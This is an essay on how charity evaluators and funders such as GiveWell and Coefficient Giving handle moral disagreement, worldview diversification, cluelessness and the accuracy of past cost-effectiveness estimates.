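His reply relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that once a cause such as farm animal welfare has the tens of millions of dollars a year that could fund its best opportunities, giving it ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. Splitting the money equally does 1 unit of good through each of the other nine and 5 through the best, for a total of 14. Giving the best one all the money does only twice 5, or 10.

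The same assumption supports splitting the money more strongly than it supports splitting it evenly. If returns fall at that rate at every scale, the donor does the most good by giving about 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, which yields nearly 16 units. If the best worldview is 100 times as good as the others, its share rises to about 99%. Karnofsky acknowledged that his argument fails when one worldview is far ahead, but after allowing for doubt about his whole way of modelling worldviews, he considered the plausible ones roughly comparable. He also said this kind of doubt was hard to model formally. Someone who starts with the 10,000-fold estimate for hens might say that he assumed his conclusion.

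His other main argument does not need a common scale. People with different values might agree, before any of them knows who will be rich, that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others should put some of it into each person's favourite cause. On Karnofsky's guess about returns, a rich person who keeps this promise achieves about half as much by her own values, while the others achieve far more by theirs than they otherwise would have. Each of them would therefore want the rule in advance. Nobody has actually made this agreement, so the argument's force depends on whether people are bound by a promise they would have made but didn't.

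Karnofsky also gave practical reasons to diversify. An organisation that already has staff in several causes can change direction quickly, advise donors with different values and apply what it learns in one cause to another. He did not think diversification made sense for an individual who gives $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident in one cause.

AIM, which launches new charities, faces a similar limit on people as well as money. In *Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization*, its staff member Joey (2024) suspects that if AIM founded more than about three to five charities a year in one area, they would compete for the same staff, funding and mentors. When a comparison depends on too many soft assumptions, as between shrimp and malaria nets, he recommends supporting the best options in several causes. He would still reject options that are clearly worse. James Snowden agrees about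 dividing effort between animals, global health and catastrophic risks, but worries that people string together plausible assumptions without defending them as their best guess. He would still choose nets over therapy, because he thinks the estimates for that comparison are good enough.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money now

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving still gives no formula for dividing money among them. It generally does so by how credible it finds each one, without converting their results to a common measure. Its reason has shifted somewhat since 2016, and it now puts most weight on the idea that worldviews may disagree about what kind of thing matters and so have no shared scale, though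 it calls this philosophical position controversial.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Its spending on technical research into AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily work out each worldview's share because, as a commenter on *Eric Dalva's quick takes* notes, Coefficient Giving now shows only selected grants on its website. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* roughly estimates that 50% of all the money effective-giving organisations move goes to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks and 10% to animals.

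Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving does combine the numbers. It sets one minimum score, which it halved to about 1,000 in July 2026, and tries to fund everything above it. To compare its grants with GiveWell's, it needs an exchange rate between the two organisations' scores.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how it set a conversion rate between its scores and GiveWell's. Researchers at each organisation scored a sample of the other's grants. Coefficient Giving scored GiveWell's grants only 11% higher than GiveWell did, but it scored its own grants about three times as high as GiveWell did, up from 1.27 times in a similar exercise in 2022. Many of Coefficient Giving's grants pay for research or policy campaigns that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal, and GiveWell is more sceptical about those.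 Giving both teams' views equal weight, Coefficient Giving decided that its scores run 1.6 times as high as GiveWell's for the same grant. It had previously used 1.18.

Coefficient Giving made a separate adjustment for values. It weights health more heavily than GiveWell does, so the exchange rate also depends on what share of the benefit of GiveWell's grants comes through health. It had assumed 50% and learned that the share was about 77%. Together, the changes made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. Coefficient Giving therefore averages the two teams' judgements about facts but keeps its own values.

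GiveWell's weakest grants beat Coefficient Giving's by a third at the new exchange rate, but at the old one they would score about 930, slightly below the bar. Coefficient Giving would then have had no reason on these grounds to move money to GiveWell. The rate changed mainly because of researchers' opinions of a small sample of grants. GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons because estimates for speculative work depend so heavily on assumptions that nobody can pin down.

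A small change in the bar can also move a lot of money. Coefficient Giving thinks GiveWell could fund many more grants only slightly worse than its current ones, while Coefficient Giving's own opportunities get worse faster. This helps explain why GiveWell's 2026 allocation grew almost sixfold when Coefficient Giving halved its bar. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving had expected GiveWell to receive a little over 10% of its 2026 giving. If it spends the full $1 billion allocation out of the $2 billion it is on track to give, GiveWell's share will be about half.

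### Fixed shares and trades

Dividing money between worldviews and spending each share separately can produce a result that is worse by the standards of both than a trade would. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny finds two moral theories equally likely. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. One theory gives much more weight to preventing extinction, and the other to not killing. If she tosses a coin for each choice, the expected score is 0 under both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she makes the choices together, she can follow each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight. She then lets two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 under both.

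The same thing can happen with the $100,000 budget. Suppose there is a third charity, which moves hens out of cages and also protects farm workers' families from infections that spread in crowded sheds. Per $1,000, it does 0.7 units of good on the people-only view and 7 on the animal-inclusive view. Neither the manager of the people-only share nor the manager of the animal-inclusive share will fund it, because the health charity does 1 unit on the first view and the hen charity does 10 on the second.

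| | People-only view | Animal-inclusive view |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 to health and $40,000 to hens | 60 | 460 |
| $100,000 to the third charity | 70 | 700 |

Both views prefer giving everything to the third charity. The bargaining formula chooses it with either fallback, and the parliament's delegates would also agree on it because it is better for both sides than the lottery.

Coefficient Giving concedes that by dividing its money "we will fail to maximize impact by any single standard", and considers this acceptable given deep moral uncertainty. That is a good answer to someone who insists that it should adopt one scale and maximise. But it does not answer the objection about trades, which applies even without a common scale because each side of a trade does better by its own standard.

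A better reply is that finding such trades is hard. Newberry and Ord note that the problem disappears if someone settles every decision at once, but that nobody could work through a decision that large. To find trades, managers who specialise in one cause would have to look for projects that are second-best by their own standards and agree on how good those projects are by someone else's. Coefficient Giving's shares also seem less rigid than the objection assumes. Its chief executive writes that it tries to equalise the good done by an additional dollar within causes "and sometimes across" them, although it still faces some budget decisions in which one worldview's gain is another's loss.

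Separate donors can trade too. A donor who cares only about people and one who also cares about hens could each promise to fund the third charity if the other does. Each has to trust the other to pay, which is less of a problem for one funder with two budgets.

But a trade can be bad even when both sides want it. Suppose two managers in the same organisation each control half of a $100,000 budget, and the good each can do rises with the square root of the money. They bet their halves on whether a government will pass a certain law, and each is 90% sure of winning. If $100,000 does 10 units of good, each expects 9 units from the bet, compared with about 7 from keeping half. But if the organisation thinks the odds are even, it expects each manager to achieve only 5 units from the bet.

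This bet is like the duel, because the managers agree only while they disagree about the facts. Under Gilboa and colleagues' rule, the organisation has no reason to act on their agreement. Funding the third charity is different if both sides accept the same estimates of how many hens and families it helps. They then disagree only about what those results are worth, so their agreement to fund it should count.

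## Whether disagreement defeats the method

A funder that gives every worldview a share of its budget no longer expects calculation to identify one best charity. Some critics think the same disagreement is a reason to give up calculating altogether. Some of their complaints hold up much better than others.

### One method, several answers

Expected value can guide donors even when it leads one to malaria nets, another to therapy and a third to hen campaigns, because donors can inspect the inputs behind each answer and tell which applies to them. An evaluator can therefore publish a conditional ranking, which states what comes first given certain values. On the figures used earlier, hen campaigns beat nets if a year of a hen's life counts for more than about 1/220 of a year of a person's. Two donors who disagree about hens can both accept this threshold and choose different charities.

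The political philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, wants evaluators to rank charities separately for donors with different moral views. They would keep their present rankings for donors who care only about total welfare. For donors who care about equality, they would give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, and for donors who care about rights, they would leave out programmes that seriously harm some people to help others. A charity near the top of every list would suit a donor who cannot choose between moral theories.

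Amy Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, thinks this gives up too much. She imagines three donors. Anne funds reproductive care for very poor women abroad, Beatriz funds it for women in the United States, and Chuck gives to his sister's group, which improves already good care in their wealthy community. If evaluators accept whatever a donor values, they have no grounds for criticising Chuck. They could still criticise Evelyn, who donates after an upsetting news story without checking what her money will do. Berg concludes that the movement needs a single standard, the good of everyone counted impartially.

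Chong-Ming Lim takes the opposite side in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, arguing that evaluators should stop treating people who fund guide dogs as misguided, because evaluators say they are open to many moral views. Training a guide dog costs $40,000 to $50,000, while preventing blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, costs $20 to $100 per person. For a donor who wants to reduce blindness anywhere in the world, trachoma treatment is at least 400 times as good. A donor who feels a special duty to blind people in her own country disagrees about values, and cost figures can't show that she is wrong.

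Lim is right about that donor, but many people who give to guide dog charities may never have chosen between those two aims. A conditional ranking cannot establish that Chuck ought to care about strangers, but he can use it to see how much help for strangers he gives up. The guide dog donor can use it to see which belief her choice depends on.

### When a calculation changes its maker's mind

GiveWell's work on chlorine dispensers shows that a calculation can lead its makers to a conclusion they did not already hold. This answers another complaint, that the result only restates the calculator's assumptions, as all arithmetic does in one sense.

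Evidence Action runs the dispensers, which stand beside rural water points so that people can treat their drinking water. In a review of the charity, GiveWell (2017) put the programme's cost-effectiveness in about the same range as that of cash transfers. The economist Michael Kremer's team then pooled the deaths recorded in trials of water treatment. According to *Dispensers for Safe Water*, the team's preliminary results led GiveWell to raise its estimate of how much the dispensers reduce young children's deaths, from 3% to 14%. GiveWell now thought dispensers were four to eight times as cost-effective as cash, and in January 2022 it recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million.

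The next surprise lowered the estimate. Evidence Action's own monitoring suggested that more than half of the people near dispensers used them, but a separate study in Kenya found much lower use. In September 2025, GiveWell provisionally cut its estimate from 7 times cash to 5 in its *Lookback* on the grant. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* reports that independent surveyors then found roughly 2 million people using dispensers in Uganda and Malawi, compared with the 5 million GiveWell had expected. If costs stayed the same, that change alone would cut an estimate of 7 times cash to about 3. GiveWell did not renew the grant. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and keeping offices that cover 55% of its operations in Uganda (Evidence Action, *Following the Evidence Even When It’s Hard*).

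Evidence changed the recommendation twice here because people could count the important inputs. The complaint is much stronger where nobody can count them, since the ranking then largely restates its inputs. GiveWell's figure for deworming stays close to what its staff expected before they saw the trial, and no survey can establish how much a hen matters.

Even then, working out what an assumption implies can give someone who holds it a reason to doubt it. Emily Oehlsen made this argument in reply to the critic whose figures implied that 0.85 years outside a cage were worth a year of human life.

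### Exact figures and rough guesses

GiveWell's staff accept part of the complaint that precise numbers make guesses look more reliable than they are. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell webinar on past grants, Alex Cohen described the temptation to reject a programme estimated to be 8 times as cost-effective as giving cash because the threshold is 10, as if the 8 were exact. The vaccination charity New Incentives was close to the threshold when GiveWell first considered it, and GiveWell now thinks its grant to the charity did about twice as much good as estimated.

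False precision can also do harm. Helen Keller Intl, the vitamin A charity, expanded into five Nigerian states with a GiveWell grant. GiveWell's state-level estimates then put some of them below its threshold, and the charity left two states soon after starting work there. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) acknowledges that the quick exits may have strained relations with state governments. The lack of a handover plan may have contributed to the later fall in the number of children reached. GiveWell now considers such data especially noisy and checks its estimates against the views of charities and health ministries.

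Staff sometimes overrule a figure. GiveWell recently considered a vaccination programme in an area where modelled data showed many deaths from preventable diseases, but good recent surveys showed that most children there were already vaccinated. Julie Faller and her colleagues decided that the modelled deaths were probably too high and turned the programme down. The model still contributed to the decision, though a sceptic might say that it came second to judgement, because without it nobody would have noticed that the two sources conflicted. The judgement itself rested on evidence about vaccination.

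Gabriel's deeper worry is that the calculations leave out anything without a number. He compares two national plans against HIV. One spends everything on condoms, which prevent more infections per dollar than drugs treat, and the other spends 10% on drugs for people who are already ill. The first does better on a count of lives saved. Most affected countries have rejected plans that leave the sick untreated, and Gabriel thinks one reason is that people value the hope of treatment. Similarly, a water system that villagers build themselves may work less well than one that contractors build, but the villagers gain skills and may look after it better.

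These are good reasons to add hope and skills to an estimate. They do not show how a donor could choose without weighing hope and skills against lives saved, since someone who prefers the second HIV plan has judged that hope is worth saving fewer lives.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023) makes a similar reply to critics who think calculators neglect political reform. If a bias towards measurable results does harm, people who want to do the most good have to correct for it. The method favours a reform campaign if the evidence suggests it is the better bet, and without such evidence the critics have no basis for preferring it either.

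Gabriel cites an estimate that trade barriers cost people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year. Suppose a $1 million campaign has one chance in a thousand of removing 1% of that cost. Its expected benefit is $1 million for each year the reform lasts. The one-in-a-thousand chance is a guess, and changing it tenfold would change the expected benefit tenfold, so an evaluator should publish a range. But anyone who thinks the campaign is worth supporting is also guessing at its chances, usually without writing the guess down.

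### Ethics presented as neutral

Gabriel distinguishes a thin and a thick version of effective altruism, the movement that many charity calculators belong to. The thin version holds only that people should use careful analysis to do the most good they can. The thick version adds that the good consists of welfare, that the right act is the one that maximises total welfare, and that trials and cost-effectiveness estimates are the way to find that act.

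In one of his examples, a donor can help two villages equally or put all the money into one, which would produce slightly more total welfare. In another, she can help literate men in cities, who would gain most, or illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are poorer. In a third, campaigners want safety laws for factories whose growth has lifted many people out of poverty but killed some workers. The laws would save workers but reduce jobs. Supporters of the thick version would fund the one village and the literate men, but not the campaign. Many other people would think at least one of these choices is unjust.

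Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, reply that Gabriel has described a narrow version of a much broader idea. This works as a defence of the movement's definition, but the broader, thin version cannot rank charities. Anyone who ranks bed nets above cash transfers has already decided how much a death counts, whose welfare matters and whether it matters who receives the benefit, so every published ranking relies on a thick version.

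Joshua Stein (2023), in *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, also doubts that evaluators' advice is neutral. If an evaluator tells Carol to give to a malaria charity instead of her local library, the advice assumes that strangers count as much as neighbours and that results matter more than other commitments. Stein suggests that evaluators should present their results as reasons to give, not as moral obligations. He admits that the advice would still lean towards judging acts by their consequences, but people with other moral views could use it.

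Some of these disagreements fit easily into a conditional ranking. Suppose the programme for the men produces 100 units of welfare and the one for the widows and disabled people produces 60. A donor who thinks that benefits to the poorer group count at least 1.7 times as much as benefits to the men should choose the second programme. GiveWell's unit of value already favours the poor to some extent, because doubling a smaller income costs less, but it gives no further priority to people who are worse off.

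Chappell thinks critics sometimes mistake a tradeoff for an injustice. A former head of Oxfam in Britain objected that ranking by cost would mean abandoning children in South Sudan, where schooling is expensive. Chappell imagines that the same money could educate 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh, so choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without schooling. A donor could still defend that choice, but she would have to say that she thought each South Sudanese child's need was more than ten times as great.

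Rights are harder to include, because on many views no amount of extra income can justify exposing workers to deadly conditions. Gabriel suggests checking recommended programmes for serious harms to individuals. This check would exclude some programmes without putting a price on a right, just as some people in the Ghana and Kenya survey refused to put a price on a life.

This complaint succeeds against any evaluator that presents its list as "the most effective charities". It has less force against one that publishes its moral weights and lets donors change them, as GiveWell does for the trade-off between lives and income. But GiveWell's spreadsheet does not let donors give extra weight to equality or rule out violations of rights.

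### Effects that nobody can foresee

Saving a child's life changes who is born for centuries afterwards, and may affect population, economic growth, politics and the climate. These distant effects may be far larger than the ones in any estimate, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. The objection is that judging acts by their consequences can't guide anyone's choices if most consequences are unknowable. Stein traces it to a 2000 article by James Lenman.

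The standard reply is that people can still predict some consequences well enough to act. This is convincing when the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad. A child who survives malaria might have a descendant who starts a war or one who prevents it, but a donor has no reason to expect one more than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out. The reply is less convincing when there are reasons to expect both good and bad effects but nobody can weigh them. A larger population may produce more ideas and more pollution, for example, and these effects may not cancel out.

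A donor in that position may be unable to give a single probability that the long-run effects are good. She could instead use every probability that her evidence allows, such as everything from 40% to 60%. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

Suppose nets do 100 units of direct good and have long-run effects worth either 1,000 or −1,000 units. The same money given as cash does 10 units of direct good and, to keep the example simple, has no long-run effects.

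| Chance that the long-run effects of nets are good | Nets | Nets with twice the direct benefit | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| 60% | 300 | 400 | 10 |

Nets are better than cash under some of these probabilities and worse under others, so the rule does not rank them. They are not equally good either. If they were, any improvement to nets would make nets better, but here doubling the direct benefit of nets still leaves the two options unranked. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

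Anthony DiGiovanni argues that donors who care impartially about all consequences are in this position across a very wide range of choices. In his view, the conflicting evidence does not favour any action over any other. He also argues that these donors cannot rely on rules of thumb instead, because preferring an option requires some argument that it has the higher expected value.

A donor could reply that her range is narrower. In the example, nets beat cash at every probability above 45.5%, so a range from 46% to 60% favors nets, while a range from 45% to 60% gives no clear answer. It is hard to see what evidence could justify choosing one range over the other, so it is as hard to be sure that the options are incomparable as it is to be sure that nets are better.

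Chappell argues that it would be indefensible to let someone die to take a gamble that one does not think is good in expectation. This is a strong point against people who use uncertainty to defend a favourite political cause. It does not fully answer DiGiovanni, who holds that saving the life is not clearly good in expectation either, once every later effect is counted. Chappell adds that donors can aim at the highest expected value without calculating it explicitly. This helps if the difficulty is arithmetic, but not if the evidence fails to settle which option has the highest expected value.

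Another reply to DiGiovanni separates effectiveness from maximising expected value. On this view, an effective donor does what a rational person who wanted to do the most good would do. Such a person's beliefs must fit the evidence, and her beliefs, wishes and intentions must be consistent with one another. She would be inconsistent if she wanted to do good but chose an option she believed would almost certainly achieve nothing. She should therefore act on what her evidence supports, without trying to calculate the value of every possible result.

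The charge of incoherence is doubtful. People buy smoke alarms they believe they will almost certainly never need, and nobody thinks that belief conflicts with their wish to be safe. The reply also leaves open what a rational person would believe about nets once all their later effects count, which was the original difficulty. But the distinction is still useful, because if expected values sometimes fail to rank two options, a donor can keep the aim of doing good effectively and look for another rule for those cases.

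One such rule is to set aside effects whose direction the evidence does not indicate and choose by the rest, which would favour nets in the example. An impartial donor who follows this rule has to justify ignoring effects that might be ten times as large, whereas a donor who mainly cares about people alive today has less to justify.

Cluelessness would remain even if all the calculators agreed. It also applies to anyone who tries to make the world better by relying on intuition or local knowledge, because those choices have distant effects too. It does not apply to people who give for other reasons, such as loyalty, gratitude or a promise.

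### Agreement about poor options

People who disagree about the best charity may agree that many others are far worse. Researchers tested part of this claim in five studies of charities that help the world's poorest people.

In the first study, researchers asked Americans online how much money an average charity would need to save as many lives as the most cost-effective one saves with $1,000. The median of the 168 answers that counted was $1,500. These respondents thought the best charity could save a life for $100 and an average one for $150. Among 200 people on the University of Oxford campus, the median estimate was that the best charity was twice as good as the average.

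The researchers then asked a similar question of 45 experts in fields such as health economics, international development and charity evaluation. The median expert thought the best charity was 100 times as cost-effective as the average. Three quarters of the experts said at least 14 times, while three quarters of the lay respondents said 4 times or less. Among 861 people who took a survey of the effective altruism movement, the median answer was 50 times.

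The survey is stronger evidence of what experts believe than of how much charities differ. The researchers started with 78 people, of whom 33 did not finish or said they were not experts. Other participants suggested some of the experts, so many may have relied on the same sources. The researchers also told the experts that the question, written for lay people, might be too vague. The *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* reports no significant link between the experts' answers and how expert they considered themselves. The researchers did not ask the experts to name the good and bad charities, so two experts could have answered "100 times" with opposite lists in mind.

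Comparing named charities provides some of what is missing. The Happier Lives Institute calculated that Pure Earth does about 3,300 times as much good per dollar as common choices such as guide dogs and help for homeless people. These were quick calculations, but even if they overstate the ratio tenfold, it would still be about 330. The institute's estimates for nets and therapy differ by only a factor of two or three under most assumptions. Evaluators who measure health and those who measure happiness can both reject guide dogs for the same reason, unless a donor gives special weight to people near her.

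### Intuition, local knowledge and rules of thumb

Disagreement between calculators would count against calculation only if people who choose in other ways agreed more. In the last of the five studies, 423 Americans chose whether to give an imaginary $100 entirely to the best charity or split it 60 to 40 between the best and an average one. Of those told that the best was 1.5 times as effective, 38% gave it everything, compared with 56% of those told that it was 100 times as effective. The other 44% of the second group had the same information but chose the split, which would do about 40% less good. They may have cared about fairness or misunderstood what the ratio implied, but the results don't show which.

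Local knowledge has a stronger claim, because people who live with a programme notice things missing from a model. To check on nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell sent interviewers to places where campaigns had run into trouble. They heard about fraud, distributors who gave extra nets to people they knew, and nets people had used to make rafts. They also heard about workers who travelled by boat to villages motorbikes could not reach. After its first two reviews of past grants, GiveWell admitted that it had talked too little to officials and experts in the places where it worked.

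But local people disagree with each other, as the survey in Ghana and Kenya showed, and those closest to a programme can be wrong about it. Evidence Action's own staff collected the figures that overstated dispenser use. They measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, and the result depends on the light and on who is looking. GiveWell thinks five or six small problems of this kind added up to the error.

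Gabriel defends a rule of thumb that many activists follow, which is to choose a just goal and stay with it. Campaigners against slavery and for civil rights gained expertise, allies and persistence this way, while donors who switch causes whenever the evidence changes may give up too early. That is a fair warning about frequent switching, but people remember the movements that won, and others just as committed may have failed. The rule also gives no way to choose the goal, so its followers disagree as much as anyone.

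Evaluators who calculate expected value can at least compare their steps to find out where they disagree, which people who choose charities by instinct can't do. GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute traced their disagreement about therapy to seven steps, and later trials brought them closer on one of these.

### How past estimates turned out

In 2013, Karnofsky said that charity evaluators had no record of results to test a formula against. GiveWell began to build one in 2025 with "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it now thinks happened. It has also reviewed its 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds iron to wheat flour in India. GiveWell estimates that the grant was about twice as cost-effective as projected, because the charity reached people at half the expected cost. *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash*, the charity's own account, reports a rise from 5 to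 12 times the cost-effectiveness of cash.

| Grant | Expected | Later estimate | Later estimate as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortify Health, India | 5 times cash | 12 times cash | 2.4 |
| New Incentives, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 |
| Nets in the Congo, 2023 | | About as expected | About 1 |
| Chlorine dispensers | 5 million users | 2 million | 0.4 |
| Helen Keller Intl, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 0.2 |

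The reasons differ. New Incentives enrolled children for about $20 each instead of $40, partly because it grew and partly because the Nigerian currency lost value, a fall GiveWell had not predicted. For Helen Keller Intl, new data showed that fewer Nigerian children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and that more children would have received supplements anyway.

If the optimizer's curse had badly distorted GiveWell's choices, most of its estimates should have fallen when checked. Of the five grants checked, two had estimates that fell and two had estimates that rose, but five grants are too few to tell, and GiveWell chose which ones to check.

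Most of the later figures are also estimates. GiveWell's staff reran the calculation with updated costs, numbers of people reached and disease data, but they did not count deaths and had no new trial of New Incentives' programme. Reviews can also contain mistakes. Twelve days after publishing its review of New Incentives, GiveWell found an error and raised its estimate of the deaths averted by all its funding for the charity from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

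The nets in the Congo are the exception, because GiveWell could compare its prediction with death rates there. In the webinar, Cohen put the fall in child deaths at about 25%, close to what GiveWell had predicted. *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, GiveWell's notes on its later $276 million grant, gives a smaller fall of 16% among children born in the year after a campaign. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14%. The match is only weak evidence, because the margin of error on the 16% runs from a fall of about a third to a slight rise. If the campaigns had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger when GiveWell combines all the children born after campaigns, because that figure is then about 2%.

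It may never be possible to check clearly what some grants achieved. GiveWell gave $13 million to Results for Development, which helped Tanzania's government supply amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug in stock rose from about 48% to 90%. The government wanted to increase the supply anyway, so GiveWell looked at medicines that the grant did not cover and found that their supply had also risen, but more slowly. Officials said the charity had improved their forecasts of amoxicillin needs. They said it had later helped them do the same for nets and HIV drugs, a benefit GiveWell had not expected. Adam Salisbury, who led the review, thinks the grant did about as much good as GiveWell had estimated, but warns that it is hard to be confident about what would have happened without it.

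Errors of two to five times can reverse the order of two programmes rated at 8 and 10 times cash, but they can't close the several-hundredfold gap between trachoma treatment and guide dogs. GiveWell expects to learn more from checks it plans in advance, and its recent safe-water grants all include surveys by outside researchers.
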